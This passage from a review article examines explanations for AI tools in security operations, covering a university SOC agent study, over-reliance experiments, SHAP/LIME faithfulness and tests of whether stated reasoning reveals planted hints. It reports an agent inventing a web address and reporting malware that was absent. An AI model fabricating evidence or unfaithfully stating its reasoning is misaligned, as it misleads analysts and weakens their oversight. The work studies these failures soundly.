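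The researchers then changed the software around the model so that whenever the agent looked something up, an automated browser also opened the service's own page and added a screenshot of it to the draft. The first ticket with screenshots came on 28 May 2026, and 105 of the 108 tickets date from that day or later. Analysts kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of those. The share of the SOC's tickets that went through the agent rose from 1.4% in the first four weeks to 47.9% in the last four.

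Banstola and colleagues attribute the change to where the two kinds of evidence come from. The model writes the text, and it can write that no service flagged an address even if it never ran the lookup. An invented result reads just like a real one, so an analyst has to run the lookup again to be sure. The browser takes the screenshot, which shows what the service displays, and this model could not fake an image because it could only produce text. The analyst can see the result on the captured page in a second or two.

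Both versions were equally accurate, since the lookups had not changed, but the screenshots made the output verifiable. Designers can therefore aim for verifiability directly, separately from accuracy and without having to explain the model. Analysts used the agent far more once they had the screenshots, even though these revealed nothing about how the model reasoned.

Some of the analysts' enthusiasm, however, may have been relief at the saved labour, and the study can't separate this from trust. Analysts at this SOC had always attached such screenshots to their reports, and reviewers expected them. With the first version of the agent, analysts still had to open all the same pages to take the screenshots, which was one of the most tedious parts of the job. The second version took the screenshots for them. A SOC that doesn't require screenshots could help settle the question by giving analysts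 a choice between the two versions.

The before-and-after figures can't show whether the screenshots led analysts to use more of the agent's drafts. The researchers scored how much of each draft's wording reached the filed report, ignoring word order. A report that an analyst wrote from scratch still scored around 50%, because it mentioned the same addresses and machines as the draft. The median score was 50.0% before the screenshots and 96.7% after, but the first figure comes from only three tickets, so one different ticket could have changed it a lot. Analysts were also still getting used to the agent, and one of the six left the SOC a week after gaining access. The researchers treat the comparison as descriptive. Analysts largely ignored the agent for four weeks, which is better evidence than the score, although the same other factors could also explain it.

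The layout of the drafts seems to have mattered too. The median score was 69.8% on tickets under the original instructions, 94.2% under a revised version that changed only the report's layout, and 98.2% under instructions that analysts wrote themselves. Part of the last result is to be expected, since a draft written to an analyst's own specification should need little editing, and the keenest users probably wrote the most instructions. Still, these analysts all did the same Tier 1 job but differed in how much raw data they wanted and in whether to mention indicators they had ruled out. A tier is at best a rough guide to the explanation someone needs, and it may be simpler to let analysts adjust the explanation themselves.

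A screenshot proves that a page displayed a certain result, but not that the result is relevant to the alert. In one ticket, an alert fired because a computer had contacted a harmless website that shows visitors their own internet address. Some password-stealing malware also contacts such a site, and the alert linked to a page about one example as background. The agent looked up that malware and reported it as though it were on the computer, even though it had noted in its own draft that no matching activity had turned up there. A screenshot of that lookup would be authentic evidence about the malware, but it wouldn't show whether the malware was on the computer.

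Screenshots also can't verify claims that the agent makes without a lookup. On another ticket, the agent named a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any tool's response. The address had the same pattern as those the alert was about, so it didn't stand out in the draft, and an analyst discovered that it was invented only by asking where it had come from. It was the only fabrication the researchers recorded in 108 tickets. An interface could make such cases easier to spot by marking every sentence that no tool response supports.

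### What analysts kept and what they cut

The university's survival rates (91% for content, 67% for verdicts and 69% for recommendations) suggest that analysts treated a draft as three separable things.

Analysts usually either kept the draft nearly whole, with a similarity score of 90% or more on 69 tickets, or, less often, rewrote most of it. When they used only part of a draft, the most common edit was to paste in nearly everything except the recommendation. Analysts who rejected a recommendation kept almost as much of the text as those who accepted one, with median scores of 94.2% and 97.2%, so a loss of trust in the investigation was not why they rejected the advice.

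The 69% for recommendations is inflated by 38 tickets on which the agent found nothing wrong and recommended doing nothing. Analysts accepted all 38 of those recommendations. They kept only 36 of the 70 recommendations, about half, on tickets where the agent's verdict was "uncertain" or "malicious". They never added a more drastic action than the agent had proposed.

On seven tickets, the agent said malicious and the analyst said benign. The researchers judged only one of these to be a clear mistake by the agent, which had reported malware that wasn't there. In five others, the agent and the analyst disagreed about how much weight to give an address's clean reputation when the traffic matched a known attack pattern. The firewall had already blocked the traffic in four of these, so the analysts saw no reason to act. They had the same facts as the agent, and more evidence of the same kind would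 not have resolved the disagreement.

On 26 tickets, analysts deleted the agent's statement that it was uncertain and closed the alert as benign. They often had good reason, as with the students' tunnels, where they knew the network well enough to resolve the uncertainty themselves.

Even so, when an analyst deletes the agent's doubt from a report, a colleague who reads it sees a firm verdict alongside evidence that, on its own, wasn't enough for the agent to reach one. Unless the analyst adds that students often run such tunnels, the colleague can't tell whether the analyst made an informed judgement or just wanted to clear the queue. Nobody independently checked whether all 26 closures were correct.

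The deletions may also reflect the agent's wording. An analyst who reads "uncertain" learns that the agent couldn't decide, but not what would help. For the tunnelling alerts, a more useful explanation would have been that the traffic is probably harmless if it comes from a student's own device, and suspicious if it comes from a server in the finance office. An analyst could check that, and would have less reason to delete it. No study has yet compared the two wordings.

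### An explanation for the travelling employee

In the case of the travelling employee, a recommendation that says only "90%, disable the account" gives the analyst nothing to check. A chart of feature weights would show that the address mattered more than the transfer, but not whether the employee is in a hotel. The following version, with invented details, takes under a minute to read.

| Part | What the analyst reads |
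|---|---|
| Claim | An attacker probably controls this account (90%). Recommended action: disable it. |
| Source evidence | Five VPN logins failed between 22:02 and 22:05, and one succeeded at 22:06, all from the same address in Lisbon (log entries attached). The account had never used this address before (search attached). A transfer of 4 gigabytes from the file server began at 22:09 and is still running (network record attached). |
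| Missing context | The tool has no access to travel bookings. Nobody has contacted the employee. |
| What would change the verdict | A booking that puts the employee in Lisbon tonight would lower the estimate to about 20%. |
| Cost if wrong | If the employee is genuine, disabling the account interrupts their work until an analyst restores it, which takes minutes once someone picks up the case. If an attacker has the account, waiting lets the transfer finish, and the SOC can't get the data back. |

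The source evidence serves the same purpose as the university's screenshots. Software should attach the log entries directly from the VPN system, because a log entry typed out by the model is only another claim. The explanation also needs to include the search behind "never used this address before", so the analyst can see how far back it went. A search that covered only a week would give the claim very little support.

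An explanation that lists the missing context saves the analyst from guessing what information the tool had. On 12 of the university's tickets, the agent's lookups failed to identify a device, a user or the contents of some traffic, and analysts found the missing information by hand. An analyst who knows from the start that the tool can't access travel bookings can go straight to the booking system. The list should come from the record of which systems the tool contacted, because a model that invents a web address could also report a search it never ran.

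Ndichu and colleagues consider explanations that state what would have led to a different output particularly suitable for SOCs, because they suggest what to investigate. In this example, the analyst would know to look for a booking. The 20% figure needs a basis, such as past cases in which the SOC checked for a booking. If the company has no such cases, it is better to write that a booking would make an attack much less likely than to invent a number.

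Stating the harm a mistake would do has the least research behind it. None of these studies tested it, and the analysts whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed disagreed about how much harm a mistaken lockout does. But the analyst is choosing an action as well as a verdict, and being 90% sure may be enough for an action that takes minutes to undo but not for wiping a laptop. The model doesn't need to estimate the harm, because a company can write a description of it once for each type of action and have managers approve it, much as they approve a playbook.

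The table doesn't include feature weights, but an engineer who wants to know why the model scores hotel logins so highly should be able to open them. Curious analysts should too, though they don't need that detail while the transfer is running, because many people in the first interview study wanted to know more about the model than the researchers had expected.

With this explanation, an analyst could reasonably disable the account before looking for the booking, because more data may be lost each minute they wait. If the alert had reached someone the next morning, after the transfer had finished and the session had closed, phoning the employee first would have been much less risky.

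## Do explanations help people catch the AI's mistakes?

Analysts would probably like the explanation for the travelling employee, but interviews can't show whether it would help them lock out fewer innocent people or miss fewer intruders. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) mentions an earlier experiment in which participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

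To test whether an explanation improves decisions, researchers include mistakes in the AI's output. They can then measure how often people accept right answers, how often they accept wrong ones (over-reliance), what share of their decisions is correct, and how long they take. If an explanation merely makes the AI more convincing, people accept more of its answers, both right and wrong. When the AI is usually right, their overall accuracy rises even though they catch fewer of its mistakes.

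### The tool analysts rarely opened

*Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, a 2022 paper by Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues for a workshop at the NDSS security conference, describes an early field test of feature attributions with working analysts. The researchers added a tool based on SHAP to a classifier that labelled files as malicious or benign. The tool showed the ten features that most influenced each label. Eleven analysts took turns handling the alerts, and the researchers logged their activity for 36 days before adding the tool and 43 days after.

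The classifier raised 2,834 alerts, but the analysis covers only the 17 that analysts promoted for further investigation. Analysts opened an older explanation display on two of the nine earlier cases and the new tool on two of the eight later ones. One analyst answered the survey about trust.

Nyre-Yu and colleagues state in their abstract that analysts made little use of the tools and that the tools did not improve the accuracy of decisions. The evidence for the claim about accuracy is very thin, because the logs show whether analysts agreed with the classifier but not whether they were right, and two cases are far too few to reveal an improvement.

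The lack of use was partly practical, since the tool sat behind a collapsed menu in a separate program and some analysts had missed the training. More fundamentally, checking why one detector had flagged a file was not part of their job. They had several detectors, which often contradicted each other, and they could look at the file itself. The university's agent later avoided the menu problem by putting its screenshots straight into the draft, but a more convenient menu wouldn't have given these analysts a reason to check one detector's explanation.

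### Four explanations on one dashboard

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four styles of explanation on a simulated SOC dashboard. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each judged 16 alerts, four with each style. The first two styles were a bar showing the AI's confidence and a written rationale of two or three sentences. The third was a counterfactual, which stated what would have changed the recommendation and sometimes included sliders for trying other values. The fourth was a hybrid, which showed a confidence bar with a rationale that people could open underneath.

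| Style | Correct decisions | Time per alert | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 |
| Written rationale | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 |

Counterfactuals led to higher accuracy than written rationales, but they took longer and felt like more work. The difference between the hybrid and the counterfactual was not statistically significant. The published table has no column headings, so the labels here are inferred from the paper's description of the results.

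This experiment can't show whether any of the four explanation styles helps people catch mistakes. Every decision came with an explanation, so all four styles could be better or worse than none. Rajhans doesn't report how many of the AI's recommendations were wrong, or how people responded to right and wrong ones separately. With 96 decisions per style, the best and worst styles differ by about 16 decisions. The paper's "trust calibration" score comes from a questionnaire about trust, so it doesn't measure whether that trust was deserved. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software, and describes the resulting guidelines as preliminary.

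The poor result for confidence bars is plausible, because a probability doesn't tell an analyst what to do. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, derive the missing step from the costs of the two possible errors. An analyst should escalate an alert when the probability of an attack is at least

C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN),

where C_FP is the cost of a needless investigation and C_FN the cost of a missed attack. If a missed attack costs ten times as much, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. An analyst who sees 30% and closes the alert as "probably harmless" has read the number correctly and still made a poor decision. Their own test of confidence displays involved no people, however. They replaced analysts with fixed rules, such as escalating only above 70%, so the extra missed attacks they report for a badly designed display follow largely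 from the rule they chose.

### Wrongly cleared emails

The best evidence on security analysts comes from a Microsoft trial of its own product. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, recruited 167 external security analysts to classify queues of 25 reported emails as malicious or harmless. A control group worked without AI, while a second group saw an agent's verdict on each email and could open a short rationale. The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono planted some by reversing verdicts and attaching rationales that suited the emails' content. Each queue had one harmless email labelled malicious and one malicious email labelled harmless.

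The control group never saw the verdicts, but its answers show how often analysts reach the same conclusion on their own.

| Agent's verdict | Same answer without the agent | Same answer with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, and right | 82% | 88% |
| Malicious, but wrong | 48% | 54% |
| Harmless, and right | 65% | 86% |
| Harmless, but wrong | 17% | 46% |

The differences for "malicious" verdicts are small enough to be due to chance. For "harmless" verdicts, analysts agreed with the agent much more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. They missed 46% of the attacks it wrongly cleared, instead of 17%.

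The overall score doesn't reflect this. The agent cleared 20 emails in each queue, including one attack. Based on the rates in the table, analysts would judge about 66% of those 20 correctly without the agent and about 84% with it. Their accuracy therefore rises even though they are nearly three times as likely to miss the attack.

The trial doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations, because no group saw verdicts without them. Analysts with the agent also started with the emails it had judged malicious, while the control group got the emails in random order. A third group had the agent's order without its verdicts, but Bono doesn't report that group's answers in this comparison. Analysts also knew that "harmless" verdicts were correct 95% of the time and "malicious" ones 80%, so they had good reason to check the "harmless" ones less.

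Bono concludes that analysts don't accept "malicious" verdicts without question, and that a SOC may as well let the agent close the emails it classifies as harmless, since analysts mostly agree with those verdicts. The first conclusion is reasonable for this trial, but the second depends on how much harm a missed attack would do. Analysts still caught 54% of the attacks that the agent wrongly cleared, and they couldn't catch any of these if the agent closed the emails without review.

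Psychologists call the tendency to defer to automated advice automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on whether language models trust security tools too readily, summarises research showing that people sometimes follow incorrect advice and sometimes miss problems that the automated aid failed to flag. A systematic review of clinical decision support found that how often users follow bad advice depends partly on how the system presents its advice and how much effort they put into verifying it. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), finds that automation bias persists with newer AI tools. That report synthesises existing research and isn't a separate experiment, but it makes it less likely that Microsoft's result is specific to phishing emails.

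### Does stated reasoning only persuade?

Stated reasoning, also called chain of thought or a reasoning trace, is the text in which a language model sets out steps towards its answer. Whether it accurately reflects what the model relied on is a separate question. Either way, it could help a reader spot a wrong answer or make a wrong answer more convincing.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this on 125 high-school graduates. Each saw eight hard maths, physics and chemistry problems with answers, four right and four wrong, from DeepSeek R1, a model that shows its full reasoning trace. The researchers chose problems that participants knew enough to follow but mostly couldn't solve, so that participants would depend on the explanation. Participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was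 right.

The researchers divided participants into five equal groups. One group saw only the answer. The others also saw the full stated reasoning, a summary of it, an argument for the answer written afterwards by another model, or arguments both for and against it.

| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
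| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Full stated reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", because they make people accept answers regardless of whether they are correct. For traces, this conclusion is inconsistent with their own table. People who saw the full reasoning accepted far more right answers and no more wrong ones. Another table puts acceptance of right answers at 60.9% and 76.0%, which doesn't affect the point. Among the answers people accepted, the share that was wrong fell from 47.3% to 41.9%. The reasoning was therefore informative on average, but it didn't help people reject wrong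 answers.

The criticism fits the one-sided argument better, since acceptance of wrong answers rose by about four points. But acceptance of right answers rose more, and overall accuracy improved.

The paper also claims that arguments for and against were the only explanation that improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. They reduced accepted errors the most, by about seven points. The summary also reduced both accepted errors and rejected right answers, but by less. Overall accuracy with arguments for and against was the same as with full reasoning, but people accepted fewer errors and rejected more right answers. That could suit a SOC that worries mainly about missed attacks.

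None of these differences is very reliable. Each condition produced only about a hundred judgements of wrong answers, so a seven-point difference is about seven judgements and could easily be due to chance. The rise of nearly 15 points in accepted right answers is harder to dismiss. But even with the best explanations, people were right only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

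The helpfulness ratings are a better reason to worry about persuasion. Participants most often found the one-sided argument helpful and gave full reasoning the lowest rating, although full reasoning led to slightly better judgements. When people called the stated reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. We can't tell from these figures whether a satisfying explanation makes people less careful or whether people who already believe an answer are more inclined to call its explanation helpful.

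Singh and colleagues report that ContextBuddy, the assistant that shows evidence for and against each type of event, improved accuracy and cut the time thirteen beginners needed by 24%. But it also suggested which data to look at, and the trial didn't separate the effect of those suggestions from that of the two-sided evidence, so the gains may not come from the two-sided approach.

### When the reviewer is another model

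An organisation might try to avoid human over-reliance by having a second language model check the first. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied how five such reviewers respond to a procedural trace, an account of the steps an AI claims to have taken. No people took part, so the results don't show how a human analyst would react.

Each model had to accept or reject restaurant recommendations that either met all of a user's requirements or broke exactly one. The evidence always included a customer review that exposed the violation. The researchers varied the trace from nothing to eight steps, including a false claim to have verified the broken requirement.

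The models rejected over 99% of the flawed recommendations, however detailed the trace was. But they also rejected 60% of the correct ones when given a detailed trace, compared with 39% without a trace. The increase came mainly from three of the five models, one of which went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to 96%.

The problem was partly that the customer reviews didn't name the restaurant. Adding the name reduced that model's wrong rejections from 96% to 65%, though longer traces still made it and two other models more suspicious. Naming the machine in each log entry should help in a SOC too, because an entry without that name is hard for any reviewer to use.

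Chen and colleagues calculate that the detailed trace is worthwhile only if a missed error does about fifteen times as much harm as a false alarm. That ratio, which might be acceptable in security, assumes that half the work is flawed. If only one item in twenty were flawed, and the rates of detection and false alarms stayed the same, a missed error would have to do nearly 300 times as much harm, because there would be much more correct work that reviewers could wrongly reject.

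### When checking is cheaper than solving

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that over-reliance is often a choice about effort, which would explain much of this. A person can accept the AI's answer, work the problem out alone, or use the explanation to check the answer. An explanation reduces over-reliance when it makes checking easy compared with the other two options.

In a simplified version, suppose the AI is wrong with probability p and a wrong answer causes the person a loss of L. The average loss from accepting without checking is then p × L. If the AI is wrong once in twenty times and an analyst regards a mistake as being as bad as losing 100 minutes, that average loss is five minutes. If investigating the alert by hand takes ten minutes, the analyst will accept the answer. The analyst will still accept it unchecked if it comes with an explanation that takes eight minutes to check,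 but will check an explanation that takes one minute.

In five studies, 731 people worked through mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI when the mazes were harder but made no difference when they were easy. The reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to follow. People also relied on the AI less when a correct answer earned them more money.

Many earlier experiments may have found no benefit because their explanations did little to make the AI's answers easier to check. In one, reading the explanation of the AI's answer to a reading question took about as much effort as reading the passage. In another, people could check an estimate of a meal's calories only by guessing the calories of each ingredient.

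*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) uses a maze to show how an explanation can help a person check an AI's answer. If the AI only says that a route exists, the person has to solve the maze to check the claim, but if it draws the route, the person can simply follow it. A list of influential features is less useful, because it describes how the model reached the answer without showing whether the answer is right.

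The attributions in the 2022 pilot were this less useful kind, since an analyst who read them still had to examine the file. Palod and colleagues deliberately chose problems their participants couldn't check, so it is unsurprising that stated reasoning didn't reduce acceptance of wrong answers. But the difficulty of checking doesn't explain why acceptance of right answers rose. Perhaps sound reasoning looks different from unsound reasoning even to someone who can't verify every step.

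The account also fits the phishing trial. In Bono's examples, the rationale for calling an email malicious cites a fake notification and a suspicious link, which an analyst can look at. The rationale for calling an email harmless is that the agent found no evidence of phishing, which an analyst can confirm only by repeating the search. Analysts deferred much more to the agent when it called an email harmless. But they also knew those verdicts were usually right, which made accepting them less risky, so we can't tell from the trial which reason mattered more.

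Where checking can't be made easy, a SOC could require analysts to record their own verdict before they see the AI's. Researchers call this kind of measure cognitive forcing. It reduces over-reliance, but Vasconcelos and colleagues report that in an earlier study it also led people to reject more correct answers, so the AI's help brought no significant overall gain. Singh and colleagues warn that experienced analysts who distrust AI may be especially prone to rejecting good advice. Analysts also save little time if they have to reach their own verdict on every alert.

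### How far do results from non-experts apply to analysts?

Unlike Palod's participants, who couldn't look anything up, an analyst can open a log or phone an employee. Analysts may also know things the AI doesn't, as the university's analysts did about students' tunnels. When Palod's participants said they already knew the solution to a problem, they judged 80.0% of answers correctly without an explanation but only 61.5% with arguments for and against. There were few such cases, but the result suggests that an explanation designed for someone who lacks the knowledge to judge an answer could hinder an expert.

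In other respects, catching mistakes is harder in a SOC. Half of the answers in Palod's experiment were wrong, so doubting them was worthwhile. An analyst whose tool is wrong once in fifty alerts has much less reason to check each one. Experiments with frequent errors could therefore underestimate how much analysts over-rely on their tools.

The people who missed 46% of the wrongly cleared emails were professional analysts, so expertise doesn't remove the problem. Seniority isn't a reliable guide to performance either. Analysts with less than a year's experience found eight or nine percentage points more of the malicious emails than the others did, perhaps because, as Bono suggests, junior analysts handle more phishing reports in their daily work. Rajhans reports that novices over-trusted written rationales but publishes no separate figures for students and analysts.

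I expect the effect of the effort of checking to carry over to analysts more reliably than any of the percentages. Evidence for an attack is often a log entry that an analyst can open in seconds, whereas the claim that an alert is harmless usually rests on searches that found nothing. Attaching those searches, as in the travelling employee's explanation, would therefore probably help most with "harmless" verdicts, which suggests that SOCs should improve those explanations first. None of these experiments tested attached searches, though.

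## Does an explanation show what the model relied on?

An analyst can open an attached log entry to check whether a verdict is right, but this doesn't show whether the model relied on that entry. Suppose a language model flags an email as phishing and explains that the link looks suspicious. The explanation is plausible if the link does look suspicious, but it is faithful only if the model relied on the link. SOC staff have seen models flag emails for their broken English instead.

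The basic test is to change whatever the explanation cites and see whether the output changes. Reading the explanation more closely won't show what the model relied on. An engineer could swap the link for a harmless one, leave the broken English alone and run the model again. If the score hardly moves, the link may have mattered less than the explanation suggests. The engineer should also run the model with the English fixed and the bad link kept, and then with both changed, because if either fault was enough on its own, removing only one won't change the score.

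An analyst judging one email often doesn't need a faithful explanation, since a bad link is a good reason to block the email whatever the model relied on. But the engineer who has to repair the model does need one, and so does the employee who writes in a second language and keeps getting blocked.

A faithful explanation can look less sensible than an unfaithful one. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier that distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. The paper's explanation method showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. An explanation listing religious words would have looked more sensible but hidden the fault.

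### Dividing a score between features

LIME makes many altered copies of an event, for example with some features removed, and asks the model to score each one. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those scores, counting the copies most like the original most heavily, and presents the weights in that sum as the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model behaves in a complicated way even for very similar events, there may be no weighted sum that describes it faithfully. They suggest showing the user how well the sum fits the altered copies, which LIME can measure.

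SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, takes its rule for sharing credit from game theory. The features are the players, and the model's score is what they earn together. If v(S) is the score when the model knows only the features in a set S, and there are n features in all, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

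where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i. The second bracket is how much the score rises when the model learns i after already knowing S. The first bracket is how often that situation would occur if the model learned the features one at a time in random order. A feature's share is therefore its average contribution over all possible orders.

A simplified version of the travelling employee's alert has only two features, the failed logins and the new address.

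| What the model knows | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.10 |
| Failed logins only | 0.30 |
| New address only | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.90 |

Two features can be added in two orders, each with a weight of one half. The failed logins add 0.20 if they come first (from 0.10 to 0.30) and 0.50 if they come second (from 0.40 to 0.90), so their share is 0.35. The new address adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.60 if it comes second, so its share is 0.45. The two shares sum to 0.80, the full rise from 0.10 to 0.90.

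Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up features in this way, only one satisfies three reasonable conditions. The shares must sum to the output, an absent feature must get a share of zero, and a feature's share must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Even so, it is easy to read too much into the shares.

If the failed logins turn out to be a typing error, the score drops to 0.40, not to the 0.55 someone might expect from their share of 0.35. On their own, the two features raise the score by 0.20 and 0.30, and their occurring together adds another 0.30. SHAP splits that extra 0.30 equally between them, so a reader can't tell from the two final numbers that it exists.

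The shares also can't show whether the employee was travelling. If travel bookings were never an input, they have no share, and the other shares still add up to 0.80. Because the shares account for the whole score, an analyst might assume they cover everything relevant to the case.

### What counts as a missing feature?

Calculating these shares requires a way to score an event using only its failed logins. Most models can't accept a missing address, so the software fills in addresses from other events and averages the scores. SHAP's results depend on which other events it uses.

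One option is to draw the missing values from any past event. This can produce events that could never happen, such as a network record that has TCP-only flags but lists a different protocol. In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) prove that two detectors can agree on every record that obeys the protocol rules and still get different explanations, because the method also runs them on records that break those rules. The explanation then partly describes how the detector treats traffic that cannot occur.

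The alternative is to draw only from events that match the known features. This avoids many impossible combinations but can give credit to a feature the model ignores. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, prove this in general, and a made-up example shows how it happens. Suppose a model looks only at whether an address is new and gives such logins 0.90. The average score is 0.10 over all logins and 0.50 over logins from abroad, because travellers often use new addresses. For a login from a new foreign address, the country's share is

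½ × (0.50 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.90 − 0.90) = 0.20,

even though the model never uses the country. If logins from abroad averaged only 0.06 at another company, the same model would give the country a share of −0.02 for the same login. An employee who was told that their location counted against them would be contesting something that had no effect. The basic test would expose this, because changing the country and keeping the address new would leave the score at 0.90.

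Mohseni and colleagues also tested overlapping features by adding exact copies of 20 features to a malware detector's data. The originals' combined credit fell from 4.08 to 2.06, almost exactly the halving their theory predicts. Detection performance didn't change. Results with a second learning algorithm were erratic, with some groups of features losing more than 80% of their credit and others occasionally gaining credit.

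They present this as a failure of SHAP with the detector held fixed, but the experiment doesn't support that claim. They attribute the erratic results to how the algorithm chooses between identical copies when it builds its decision trees. It builds trees only during training, so the detector must have been retrained. If the retrained detector did use the copies, SHAP's attribution to them was correct. The warning still holds for anyone reading a chart, because several related measurements of a packed file can each receive a small share of the credit even when together they determined the verdict. A low rank therefore doesn't show that a property was unimportant.

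### Six criteria for security tools

A SOC needs more than a proof to choose between explanation methods. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) proposed six criteria and applied them to six methods on four neural networks. Two of the networks detected Android malware, one detected malicious PDF files, and one looked for vulnerabilities in source code. LIME, SHAP and the security-specific method LEMNA treated each network as a closed box and only altered its inputs. Plain gradients, integrated gradients (IG) and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) used the network's internal parameters.

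| Criterion | What a good explanation does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive accuracy | Removing the top-ranked features quickly lowers the score for the original verdict | IG and LRP did best overall |
| Sparsity | It gives only a few features much weight | The three methods with internal access did best |
| Completeness | It exists for every input | On one Android detector, over 65% of the data got no usable explanation from methods that alter inputs |
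| Stability | It is the same on every run | Without internal access, less than half of the top features recurred on average |
| Efficiency | It arrives without delaying the analyst | Averages ranged from 5 milliseconds to 3 minutes |
| Robustness | An attacker can't detach it from the verdict | Weak for all six |

Descriptive accuracy expresses the basic test as a number. The researchers removed the highest-ranked features step by step and measured how fast the score fell. They summarised each result as the area under a curve, where lower is better because it means the score fell faster. IG averaged 0.431, LIME 0.582 and SHAP 0.823, so removing the features that SHAP ranked highest often made little difference to the score.

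Completeness failed because a few features make an app look malicious to the model, while a great many make it look benign. Randomly removing features from a benign app therefore hardly ever changes the verdict to malicious, so the method has nothing to compare. This is a problem for a SOC because it affects "harmless" verdicts, which analysts already find the hardest to check.

SHAP's top features overlapped by 28% on average between runs on the same file, and LIME's by 35%. An analyst who reopened a ticket could find a different set of reasons for the same verdict. These figures apply to versions that rely on random sampling. With n features there are 2ⁿ possible sets, over a billion for 30 features, so general-purpose SHAP samples only some of them. Other versions, including all the SHAP set-ups in El-Mahmoud and colleagues' audit, use a fixed calculation and give the same answer every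 time.

An explanation can be the same on every run and still not show what the model relied on. The audit covered four intrusion-detection datasets and three types of model. Standard LIME returned identical top features on every run in six of the twelve combinations of dataset and model. When the researchers changed its sampling so that the altered records obeyed network rules, the average overlap in those six fell to 57.5%. A SOC that tested only the standard version would have concluded that the explanations were perfectly reliable. The researchers changed the sampling and the correction of invalid records together, so they can't tell which caused the drop.

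A stricter version of the stability test also changes the event slightly. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) describes such a test for attacks on internet-connected devices. The test shifts measurements such as traffic rate by a small fraction of their normal spread, keeps only the cases where the prediction and its confidence stay much the same, and checks whether the explanation stays the same too.

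### Do the methods agree with each other?

If LIME and SHAP both described what a model relied on, they should usually name the same features. In an illustration by Rastogi and colleagues, eight attribution methods all pick out the username "admin" in a log line about a failed login. El-Mahmoud and colleagues measured much lower agreement. They compared 66 pairs of set-ups on each dataset and found average rank correlations between 0.256 and 0.309, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

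Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because many pairs explained different models, which may rely on different things. But when LIME and SHAP explained the same neural network on one dataset, their correlation was −0.137, so at least one of them must have explained it poorly. Agreement wouldn't have proved much either. The two most similar methods in the audit reached a correlation of 0.971 on one dataset, but both measured change from the same reference point.

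Asking which explanation makes more sense to a security expert can't reliably settle such disagreements, because a detector can learn to rely on the wrong features. *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025) compares SHAP with a logic-based method partly in this way. SHAP was less stable across attacks of the same class and missed some features that are central to how the attacks work. Missing those features is a fault in SHAP only if the detector relied on them. Otherwise, a faithful explanation should leave them out.

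Explanations examined by Warnecke and colleagues suggested that their PDF malware detector relied partly on the number of US-letter-sized boxes in a document, which has hardly anything to do with security. The detector also used the presence of JavaScript, which is reasonable, since 88% of the malicious files in the data contained it and only 6% of the benign ones did. An expert who graded explanations by plausibility would have marked down the ones that pointed to the boxes.

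Even the removal test depends on a choice by the evaluator, who has to put something in place of the removed feature. El-Mahmoud and colleagues replaced features with average values and measured whether higher-ranked ones had a larger effect. Under the standard set-ups for a neural network, IG came second and DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP, third. With the rule-aware set-ups, those two swapped places, and LIME's result went from mildly positive to slightly negative. SHAP came first both times, although it did badly in the 2019 tests on other data. A vendor's claim that its explanations are faithful therefore means little unless the vendor also states which model, data and replacement values it used.

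### Stated reasoning and planted hints

A language model can explain its answer in words, which are much easier to read than a chart of weights. The model generates its stated reasoning before its answer, so the reasoning can affect the answer, but it can also leave out something that had a greater effect.

Researchers test whether an explanation shows what a model relied on by adding a hint to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer, faithful reasoning should mention it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) on 498 multiple-choice exam questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. Some hints suggested that the user favoured a particular answer, while others hid an answer in metadata or in a visual pattern. Hints changed the model's answer in 10,276 cases.

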